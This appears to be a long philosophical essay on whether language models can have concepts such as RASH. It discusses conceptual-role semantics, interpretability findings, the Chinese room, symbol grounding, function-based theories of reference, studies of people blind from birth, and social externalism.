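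People can't inspect each other's procedures, so Pask used "teachback", in which one person explains a topic and the other explains it back in their own way and says how they arrived at the explanation. The first person then follows that explanation to see whether it produces the same relation. They agree when each can get the right result by following the other's explanation. For example, a doctor might tell a parent to press a glass against a child's rash and call an ambulance if the spots don't fade. Repeating this would show only that the parent remembers it. But if the parent can explain that the glass pushes blood along the vessels, so spots that stay must be blood that has leaked out, they could work out that a clear plastic ruler would also do.

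Pask and his colleague Bernard Scott used teachback in experiments where students learned to classify imaginary Martian animals. Some students built up the classification step by step, while others started from an overview. Students could learn to teach the classification back using either approach. Teachback can therefore show that two people produce the same relation, but not that they produce it in the same way.

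Pask thought that machines, like people, could take part in a conversation. He distinguished the organised set of procedures that holds a conversation from the brain or machine that runs it, and thought the same set could run in either. Jog (2026), in *Conversational Co-Design With Machine Agency*, applies Pask's theory to current chatbots and concludes that they only simulate conversation, because a real participant can change its own goals and rules in response to the other participant. This requirement is stricter than teachback, and Jog offers no test of it. A chatbot that explained the glass test in new words and corrected a parent's version would pass teachback, at least on that topic.

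### Why good answers are not enough

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that conversation alone can't show whether a machine understands. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would do as well as a person in Turing's game, and in a spoken teachback too, without understanding anything. Nobody could build it, since 1,000 words are enough to make 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work like this, because they produce text that was not in their training material. But Block's example still shows that understanding depends on how a system arrives at its answers, even though the machine is impractical.

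*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. One program predicts how far an object will fall by looking up the time in a table of observations. Another calculates it as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On an imagined test, the table gets 83 per cent of the answers right and the formula only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding consists in a good score, the table understands falling better, but someone who treats the score as evidence of understanding can prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time and also works for times nobody has measured.

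### From functionalism to conceptual roles

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the idea that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state, every animal that feels pain would have to be capable of that state, including the octopus, whose brain is very different from ours. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects make it pain. Injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause distress and attempts to escape. Philosophers call the claim that different materials can support the same functional state "multiple realisability".

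Gilbert Harman and Block extended this idea to the content of thoughts, a view called conceptual-role semantics. Applied to a machine, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What makes an internal state a particular concept is its role, meaning what brings it into play, which inferences it takes part in and which actions it leads to.
2. Different materials can support the same role.
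3. A language model can have an internal state with the role that RASH has in people.
4. Therefore, a language model can have RASH.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Most of the dispute is about the first and third, because few people think that only protein could support the right pattern of causes.

Premise 1 is most convincing for logical words. Someone who infers "it itches" from "it itches and it burns", and who infers the longer claim from "it itches" and "it burns" together, has the concept AND. It is hard to see what else they would need. The premise also explains how two names for the same disease can differ in cognitive significance, because a patient who doesn't know that shingles is herpes zoster draws different inferences from the two names.

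RASH is harder, because people apply it to what they see and feel. Harman therefore included perception and action in a concept's role. Block preferred to keep the role inside the head and to treat reference to the world as a separate part of meaning. A chatbot that works only with text could have much of the role Block had in mind but would lack a large part of the role Harman described.

### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

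The best-known application of this theory to language models is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Critics had held that a model trained only on text can't have meanings because it has no contact with the things words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill answer that many meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", don't refer to anything we can point to, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although there isn't one.

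Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. People picture a small piece of gummed paper, but they would also recognise a stamp made of glass, one larger than a house, or a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. The concept POSTAGE STAMP therefore depends on PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards changed how people pay, everyone immediately knew they could buy stamps with them. Following Block, they compare this to the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without quite defining any of them.

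The example shows that nobody learns POSTAGE STAMP from a list of stamps. Piantadosi and Hill draw the stronger conclusion that reference can't determine the concept, because nobody could have considered every possible stamp. This doesn't follow, because a concept can refer to things its owner has never considered, as RASH refers to rashes that will break out next year. Their claim that reference is one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, is more plausible.

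Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a network could acquire a role without starting with the concept. They model this on Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic that builds familiar objects out of functions. For example, let TRUE be a function that takes two things and returns the first, and let FALSE return the second. Then define AND so that AND(*p*, *q*) is *p*(*q*, FALSE). If *p* is TRUE, this returns *q*. If *p* is FALSE, it returns FALSE. These are the results that "and" should give, although the functions only choose between two items. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training adjusts a network's numbers until its internal states affect one another in the way that human concepts do.

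Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can be enough to learn a concept's role because people's concepts shaped the text. A learner can work back from the text to the concepts, much as physicists worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. They also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place, although its training data included none. These cases make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much of a role any particular model has recovered. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and claim only that models have some important parts of human meaning and can gain more. They compare this to people's concept of water, which already had a meaning before chemists discovered H₂O and became richer afterwards.

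*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects this defence, arguing that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. Even if a model's words are meaningless, its internal states may not be. A person who reads French sentences aloud phonetically may not mean anything by them, but still has concepts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

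### What researchers have found inside the models

The theory concerns internal states, which researchers can now examine in much more detail than in 2022. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together many of the results. At each stage of processing, a model turns its input into a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, and they call these patterns features.

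A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to many descriptions of it in several languages, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when a user asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. A feature for rashes would have to pass the same checks. It should respond to "itchy red patches" as well as to "rash", and less to bruises, and altering it should change the model's medical advice.

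Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding, the first of three levels. At the next level, a model connects features into facts and keeps track of a changing situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to make a square appear empty, the model chose moves that suited the altered board, so the numbers played the role of a record of the board.

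At the highest level, a model finds a principle that connects many facts. Researchers trained a small model to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. At first it memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it could also add pairs it had never seen. The researchers found that it turned each number into an angle, with 113 as a full circle. To add 55 and 71, it combined angles of about 175 and 226 degrees. The total, 401 degrees, is 41 degrees past a full circle, which is the angle for 13, the right answer.

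But larger models often reach the right answer in a way that no person would. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the sum at about 92 and others to work out that it ends in 5 or in 95. Together these give 95. Beckmann and Queloz find such parallel mechanisms throughout language models and conclude that the models' understanding is radically different from ours.

Whether the model then lacks the human concept of addition depends on how much detail belongs to a role. People add 36 and 59 in different ways, some by carrying the one and others by adding 60 and taking away 1, and we don't say that they have different concepts of addition. The intermediate steps therefore shouldn't all count as part of the role. But if none of them counted, Block's look-up machine would have every concept we have. A reasonable compromise is to require internal states that depend on one another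 roughly as the inferences do, and to leave open how the system gets from one state to the next.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each of the main philosophical theories of representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from selection during training. One experiment they discuss comes close to testing a conceptual role directly. Researchers gave GPT-4 stories about an object that might be a mop, and varied why it was made, what shape it had and how it was used. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's shape and use than to its history. The researchers were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops, since they had only its answers to go on.

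Goldstein and Levinstein also report that some models can tell that A is B but not that B is A. In 2023, for example, a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother often failed to name her son. A person who knows the first fact can normally work out the second, so the model's representation had only part of the usual role. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action than about representation. AI agents that write software make plans and revise them when a test fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. But the user sets their goals, and small changes in wording can change what they do. This leaves the third premise in doubt for RASH, because part of the concept's role in a doctor is to make her act consistently when she finds a rash.

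### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He compares the shapes of the characters, follows the instructions and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written. He doesn't understand a word of it. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that a computer running such a program doesn't understand Chinese either.

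The systems reply to this argument is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the book and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although no single nerve cell does. Chen and colleagues similarly say that a person and a program might together understand a logic problem that neither understands alone.

Searle answered that he could memorise the whole book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders reply that his head would now contain two systems, and that the one answering in English doesn't know what the other understands. Searle thought this was absurd, since the Chinese system would know only which shapes follow which.

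Searle's argument assumes that he would notice any understanding in his own head, and the defenders can reasonably question that. But they have shown only that the second system might understand Chinese. To show that it does, they need the first premise, which Searle denies.

The thought experiment is more helpful when we ask what is missing from the room. Suppose Searle has an itchy rash on his arm and receives a question about rashes. He copies out excellent advice without realising that it applies to him. For a Chinese speaker, the character, the itch and the decision to see a doctor are all connected. Harman could say that these connections belong to the role of RASH, so the room doesn't have the whole role. That is a good answer to Searle, but it also implies that a text-only chatbot has at most part of the role.

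### Ten inferences about a rash

The other main objection is about how much of a concept's role two thinkers have to share. On the view philosophers call holism, every inference counts, so any difference in belief produces a different concept. A doctor and a diagnostic program that agreed on eight out of ten inferences would then have different concepts.

| From | Infer | Doctor | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
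| There is a rash | The skin has changed | Yes | Yes |
| There is a rash | It may itch | Yes | Yes |
| It began soon after a new medicine | The medicine may have caused it | Yes | Yes |
| There is a fever, and the spots don't fade under a glass | This is an emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Several people in the house have it | It may be catching | Yes | Yes |
| It is a band of blisters on one side | It may be shingles | Yes | Yes |
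| It appears only under a watch strap | It may be an allergy | Yes | Yes |
| The rash has gone | The illness behind it may remain | Yes | Yes |
| The skin isn't red | There may still be a rash | Yes | No |
| A patient describes a rash | Someone should examine it | Yes | No |

If all ten inferences make RASH the concept it is, the doctor and the program have different concepts. When the doctor examines a patient with dark skin and writes "rash", and the program reports "no rash", the two reports wouldn't contradict each other, because "rash" would mean something different in each. The same would be true of two doctors who disagreed about watch straps. This theory can't settle whether people share concepts with machines, because it prevents people from sharing concepts even with one another.

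One remedy is to count only privileged inferences, the ones that anybody must accept to have the concept. For BACHELOR, this might be the inference to "unmarried". If only the first inference in the table is privileged, the doctor and the program share RASH but disagree about what rashes are like, which seems right. But a bruise is also a change in the skin, so this inference can't distinguish RASH from BRUISE. We would have to add more privileged inferences, and it isn't clear which. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody has found a principled line between truths that hold because of meaning and truths that hold because of how the world is. Beckmann and Queloz rely on such a line when they separate understanding a concept from knowing facts. They set the dispute aside because, they say, both sides accept some difference between the two kinds of connection. A rough distinction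 is enough for classifying research findings, but a test of whether two concepts are identical would need a more exact one.

The other remedy is to stop requiring identical roles and measure how similar they are. The doctor and the program then score 8 out of 10, or 0.8. But some inferences matter more than others. If the emergency and the rash without redness count five times as much as the rest, because mistakes about them are dangerous, the program gets 12 out of 18, and its score falls to 0.67. For a program that only books appointments, a designer might ignore the last two rows, and the score would be 1.

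Similarity, unlike identity, is also not transitive. Suppose a match requires a similarity of at least 0.8, counting all rows equally, and a second program differs from the first on two rows where the first agrees with the doctor. The doctor matches the first program and the first program matches the second, but the doctor and the second program agree on only six rows. In a team of several people and machines, each member could therefore match the next without all of them matching one another.

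Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a deeper difficulty in the early 1990s. To count the fever inference as one that the doctor and the program both draw, we have to assume that they share the concept FEVER. If they share it only to some degree, we need another table to measure that degree, and the same problem arises for that table. One way out is to compare the overall pattern of relations without first matching the items, as some measures of similarity between representations do. Another is to match items by what they refer to, but then whether two concepts are the same no longer depends on role alone.

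Similarity seems the better remedy because it fits how people's knowledge differs and how models improve. But it weakens the original claim. A defender can no longer say that the program has the doctor's concept, only that its concept is close enough for a particular purpose.

### What counts as evidence on this view

If a concept's role in thought makes it the concept it is, how developers trained a model tells us little by itself about whether the model has that concept. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to argue that, because developers trained a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. That argument leaves out post-training and rests on confusing the aim of training with everything the trained model does. A high score on familiar questions is also weak evidence that a model has a concept, since the model may have seen similar questions or may rely on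 a superficial pattern.

Better tests require inferences in unfamiliar combinations and in both directions. A tester might describe a rash without using the word, change one detail, and see whether the right conclusions change and the others don't. Doctors should take the same test, because the program's disagreement with one doctor means little if two doctors disagree just as often. Researchers can then look for the internal state behind the answers and alter it, as they did with Othello-GPT. If the advice about fever and medicines changes as it should, the state probably plays that part of the role.

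Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different sets of things can stand in the same pattern of relations, so the pattern alone doesn't settle which of them a state represents. Othello-GPT's internal record would fit a game with two kinds of seed as well as it fits one with black and white discs. Even if a model's network of medical inferences matched a doctor's in every respect, we would still need a reason to say that it is about rashes.

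## The view that a concept needs contact with what it is about

Many philosophers and psychologists think a program's internal states can be about rashes only if something connects them with rashes. They call this connection grounding. Some say it requires senses or a body, while others say a machine trained only on text can have it.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that gives only Chinese definitions. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds only more characters to look up, and never gets off what Harnad called the merry-go-round. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts from texts alone, but they already had a language and knew what sort of thing people write about. Harnad's harder case is a learner with no first language. He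 thought a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his claim that the meaning we find in such symbols is "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) models a dictionary mathematically, as a network in which each word depends on the words that define it. Suppose a dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large". A learner who knows "not" and "small" can work out "large", but one who knows only "not" can't work out either. Real dictionaries are full of such loops, so a learner has to get some words from outside the dictionary and can then learn the rest from definitions. This means that only some concepts need contact with what they are about. Someone who already has SKIN, PATCH and ITCH might get RASH from a definition, without any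 contact with rashes.

Harnad's solution was to give the system two kinds of representation that aren't symbols. One kind preserves the shapes that objects project onto the senses. The other picks out the features that stay the same from one horse to the next, so the system can tell horses from other things. A system that had grounded HORSE and STRIPES in this way could learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it encountered. Harnad still thinks that chatbots lack this grounding. In *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that they do so well anyway partly because human language, at a large enough scale, constrains what can sensibly come next.

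### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a story. Two English-speaking castaways live on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk but would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it would not know what the words referred to.

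That prediction has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways never discover the octopus's deception. This version no longer makes a testable prediction and relies instead on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing to the octopus, however useful they are to the castaways.

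The intuition is strong, but it may depend on the octopus having learned only by listening, so that whether a catapult worked never affected what it learned. The castaways could instead have built the catapults it described and complained when they fell apart, and the octopus could have changed its advice until the catapults threw coconuts. It still wouldn't have seen a coconut, but its messages would then depend on what coconuts and catapults do, so it is less obvious that they would be only about other messages.

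### Concepts that depend on a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, thought a mind needs a body. Knowing what a chair is includes knowing how to sit on one, and he doubted that any list of facts could capture this skill. The skill also depends on the kind of body we have, since ordinary chairs would be no use to us if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's.

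Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who tried to give a program common sense by entering facts one at a time, answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine had been blind from birth and had never used her hands to explore anything, but she knew a great deal from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world. This is a reasonable reply, but if so little bodily experience is enough for so many concepts, most of them can't depend on the particular skills that Dreyfus described.

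The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a more exact version in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). He is an empiricist about concepts, meaning he thinks they are made from the materials of perception. Thinking about dogs means calling up some of the states that seeing, hearing or stroking a dog would produce. A chatbot that works only with text has no such materials, so on this view it can't have DOG or RASH, though a machine with a camera might. Concepts like JUSTICE are harder for Prinz because justice has no particular appearance. He explained them partly through emotions and partly through words, which a chatbot does have.

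Some of the evidence for embodied theories comes from brain scans, which show, for example, that reading the word "kick" activates parts of the brain that control the legs. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reports the common complaint that much of this evidence is correlational, so the activity could be part of understanding the word or merely accompany it. The athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs, can understand that someone kicked the winning penalty. Most people may think about kicking partly with the areas that control their legs, but this doesn't make those areas necessary for having the concept.

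### What GPT-3 was for

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin made a narrower argument, which doesn't assume that concepts require a body or senses. He argued that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI first released in 2020 without post-training, couldn't represent skin or rashes because of its function.

1. To have the concept RASH, a system must be able to form internal states that are about rashes.
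2. An internal state is about rashes only if it has the function of carrying information about them.
3. The parts of a system get such functions from the function of the whole. They carry the information that the system needs to do its job.
4. GPT-3's job was to continue text in a likely way, and for that it needed information about words.
5. So GPT-3 could represent the word "rash", but not rashes.

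The idea of a function explains how a state can be mistaken. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it kept animals with hearts alive. A heart has therefore failed if it doesn't pump, but not if it pumps silently. In the same way, a state whose function is to signal rashes has failed if a bruise sets it off.

Butlin distinguished two kinds of function of an artefact. Its proper function is what its makers meant it to do when they gave it its form. An expedient function is a use that people find for it without changing its form. A screwdriver's proper function is to turn screws, while opening a tin of paint is an expedient function. Similarly, a clinic that used GPT-3 to sort patients would have given it only an expedient function. Butlin held that only proper functions determine what a system's state is about. We mention what a state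 is about to explain the system's behaviour, and a use that never shaped the system can't explain why it behaves as it does.

The argument doesn't count against machines in general. A triage chatbot meant to diagnose a patient needs accurate information about her skin, because its advice will be wrong if that information is wrong. Butlin thought such a chatbot could represent rashes even if all its information about her came as text.

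One objection is that GPT-3 seemed to know facts. It correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test without seeing any worked examples. Butlin replied that GPT-3 could name the king before John because people often write that John succeeded Richard I, and that we would expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions too.

This is plausible for a fact that many sentences state in much the same way, but less so for other cases. Philosophers often illustrate the difficulty with a frog that snaps at flies but also at other small dark things that move. The state that triggers its tongue could be about flies or about small dark moving things, and the two usually occur together in a pond, as rashes and talk of rashes do in medical text. But if a model had a feature for rashes that worked across languages with no words in common, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, it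 would be strained to say that the feature was only about words.

Butlin's way of distinguishing the two kinds of function seems better for explaining what a machine does than one that also counts the intentions of people who deploy or use it, as a critic might propose. If those intentions counted as well as the makers', the clinic could give GPT-3 a medical function simply by deciding to use it for medicine. What GPT-3's states were about would then change whenever the clinic changed its mind, even if nothing in the machine changed.

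### Five things that people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a similar account of function but reach a conclusion more favorable to machines. They call their version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem because neural networks work with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish five connections that researchers call grounding, each of which can be illustrated with RASH.

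| Kind of grounding | What it connects RASH to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Rashes themselves |
| Sensorimotor | The look of blotchy skin, the feel of an itch, the movement of scratching |
| Relational | Other concepts, such as SKIN and FEVER |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "rash", once the two have cleared up any confusion |
| Epistemic | A store of facts, such as a medical database |

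They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. They make an exception only for logical words like "and". Their argument counts against Harnad's own sensorimotor solution. A mental picture of blotchy skin doesn't explain how thought refers to the world, because something also has to make it a picture of a rash. Harnad could answer that his system could sort real horses from real cows, which connects it to horses. But then the successful sorting explains the connection, and the pictures are only one way to do the sorting.

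### How a model trained on text might refer to rashes

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. First, an internal state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information and the system uses it. Smoke meets the first condition but doesn't represent fire, because carrying that information isn't its function.

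Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who had seen and scratched rashes wrote about them, and the models learned from that writing. Much human knowledge is indirect too. For example, most of us know about enriched uranium without having been near it.

The second condition is harder, and here Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. If the judges who score the model's answers favour those with fewer falsehoods, an internal state that helps the model give true answers about rashes will tend to survive the training because of what rashes are actually like. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state has acquired the function of tracking rashes. The model can still make mistakes, since having a function doesn't guarantee performing it.

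Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, objected in 2024 that post-training is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a system's states are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a state refers to is independent of how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states that refer to things, and a very capable machine might have none. This answers Grindrod's point, but the argument still requires that post-training favoured particular states because they track rashes, and good answers alone don't show that it did.

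They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model only predicts text, can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can save space by keeping track of the situation behind the words. Their best example is the record of the board in Othello-GPT, the small model that learned from lists of moves. If they are right, Butlin's fourth step needs more argument, because a system trained to predict words may need information about the things that make people write them. But Othello has strict rules and only 64 squares, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to be enough only in limited domains. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers a related possibility, in which relations among a model's states match relations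 among things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The system also has to use the match, and the paper treats whether it does as an open empirical question.

The emphasis on history has a strange consequence. Suppose an untrained network's random starting numbers happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same answers, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained network's states would refer to nothing until further training gave it a history. Anyone who thinks a concept is whatever plays the right role in thought will find this hard to believe, because the states play the same roles in both networks. The case never arises in practice, but it shows exactly where the two views disagree.

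Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about reference, reference isn't enough for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use such grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it is. They point out that cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding anything about them. Grounding also isn't enough for a concept if concepts require systematicity. Butlin thought a medical chatbot could probably meet that requirement too, because it would have to represent swelling on an ankle or an abdomen and form guesses that go beyond what the patient has just typed.

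### When the judges are wrong

Butlin's verdict does not apply to most current assistants, because post-training shapes them to do more than continue text. By his reasoning, a model trained to give correct medical advice has a proper function that concerns patients. But *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) objects that this training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, since the model learns from what people wrote and how they judged its answers.

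This problem is more serious when the judges' mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose they score 100 answers about rashes and get five of the scores wrong. If the five are random slips, the model cannot predict them and does best by tracking rashes. But suppose all five come from a shared belief that rashes are always red, which leads the judges to mark down correct answers about dark skin. Training would then favour a state that tracks the judges' beliefs, which fits all 100 scores, over one that tracks rashes, which fits only 95.

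The objection is right about shared errors, but it doesn't show that post-training can only teach a model what people believe. Developers can also score answers against laboratory results, or check whether a program runs. The same model may therefore have states about the world in one subject and about human opinion in another.

### Images, tools and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problem. They discuss CLIP, a system that learned to match photographs with their captions. Its only standard of success is a correct match, so they doubt that its states refer to the things in the photographs. They seem too strict, given their own argument about predicting text. If keeping track of the Othello board is an efficient way to predict moves, keeping track of what is in a photograph should be an efficient way to choose its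 caption.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same test to robots. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps and a robot carried them out, but nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its internal states referred to no more than they had before. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they contrast such systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language, the robot's body position and its actions together. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot get something done. This is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind, although the robots still lack bodily needs, such as the need to sit down.

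By the same reasoning, a tool's effect depends on whether the model gets it during or after training. If a clinic lets a trained model look up biopsy results, the model's answers may improve, but the tool played no part in forming its internal states. If developers instead train the model with the tool and reward correct diagnoses, training is more likely to preserve internal states that track disease. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that in a system made of several models and tools, it isn't clear which part has the representations.

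They also warn that the contents may be alien, since a state could refer to something in the world that no human word picks out. For example, a medical model might have one state for everything that is treated with the same cream, including some rashes and some insect bites. It would then have contact with the world without having our concept RASH.

### What models miss about touch and movement

These arguments are about reference, but contact with things may also affect people's conceptions of them, which are easier to measure than reference. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick suggests comparing models trained only on text with models that have some other connection to the world. If the two kinds of model don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the questions at hand.

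Qihui Xu and colleagues made such a comparison in a study published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. They used 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), describes both surveys. The Glasgow survey has nine scales, such as how pleasant or familiar a word is, and an average of 33 people rated each word. The Lancaster survey has 11 scales for how strongly people experience a thing through each sense and how much they use parts of the body, such as the hands or feet, in dealing with it. Xu and colleagues asked language models for the same ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

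The models' ratings were most like people's on scales that have little to do with the senses or movement, less like them on sensory scales, and least like them on movement scales. Models with visual training came closer to people on visual scales. One would expect this if experience contributes something to people's conceptions that models don't fully recover from text. The visual models also differed from the others in size and training, but that wouldn't easily explain why they improved on vision in particular.

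The study leaves open whether the missing features can be put into words. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports a later finding that models improve substantially when researchers train them further on some of the human ratings. Those ratings are only numbers, so the models improved without gaining a body. Part of the gap may therefore come from what people don't bother to write down, such as the fact that we hold cups in our hands. Researchers can't raise a child on text alone to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute, but Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest using models for this purpose.

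The ratings also don't establish what a model's concepts refer to. Someone who has never cooked might badly misjudge how much people use their hands to make bread, but they would still be thinking about bread.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is a good test of whether a concept needs a particular kind of experience, because people blind from birth can neither see nor touch it. John Locke wrote of a blind man who concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. But according to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, modern studies find that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours are arranged in a circle.

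Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, tested whether blind people share sighted people's tendency to judge red heavier than yellow. People who had been blind since early life did, though less strongly. So language can pass on at least part of an association that seems to depend on sight, but apparently not all of it.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, on their knowledge of how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour, with smaller differences in other judgements. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger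 than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

The disagreement about colour is surprising, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and Bedny concluded that blind people often work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A blind person can infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, but can't infer its colour that way.

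A second study, in 2021, asked blind and sighted people why things have the colours they do. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. People can therefore understand how colour works without seeing it, even when they are unsure what colour a thing is.

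In 2007, Andrew Connolly and colleagues gave people three fruits or vegetables at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Colour affected the choices of sighted participants but not those of blind participants, even the ones who could name the colours accurately. Those participants knew the colours but didn't use them to judge similarity. A chatbot that can say what colour a tomato is may also fail to use colour in this way, and asking it only for the colour wouldn't reveal this.

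These results make it harder to claim that having the concept RED requires having seen red. (Whether seeing red gives people an additional concept of the sensation is a separate question.) The results are less of a problem for Harnad, whose view requires only that some words be connected with the senses. Blind people have many such words, while a text-only chatbot has none.

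## The view that machines acquire our concepts by using our words

Social externalists think a community's words help to fix what its members' concepts refer to, and some of them think chatbots can get concepts from us in the same way that people get them from one another. They start from the fact that people depend on others in this way. Someone blind from birth can ask about a shirt's colour by asking whether it is red, because other people see colours and talk about them. Sighted people depend on others in much the same way. Few of us could recognise a virus, but we can worry about one and ask a doctor about it.

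### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If he had pointed to an elm and called it a beech, he would have been wrong, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. But he thought much the same things about both kinds of tree, so nothing in his head could explain why the word referred to one and not the other. He argued that a community divides up the work of language, so botanists can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them.

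The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it affects his wrists and fingers. One day he tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so the man can't have it in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

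Burge then imagined the same man in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for some conditions of the thigh. His body, his pains and everything he has heard about the disease are the same. When he says there that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, he may well be right, and he isn't thinking about arthritis in our sense, because nobody around him has a word for it. The difference in what he thinks must therefore come from the people around him.

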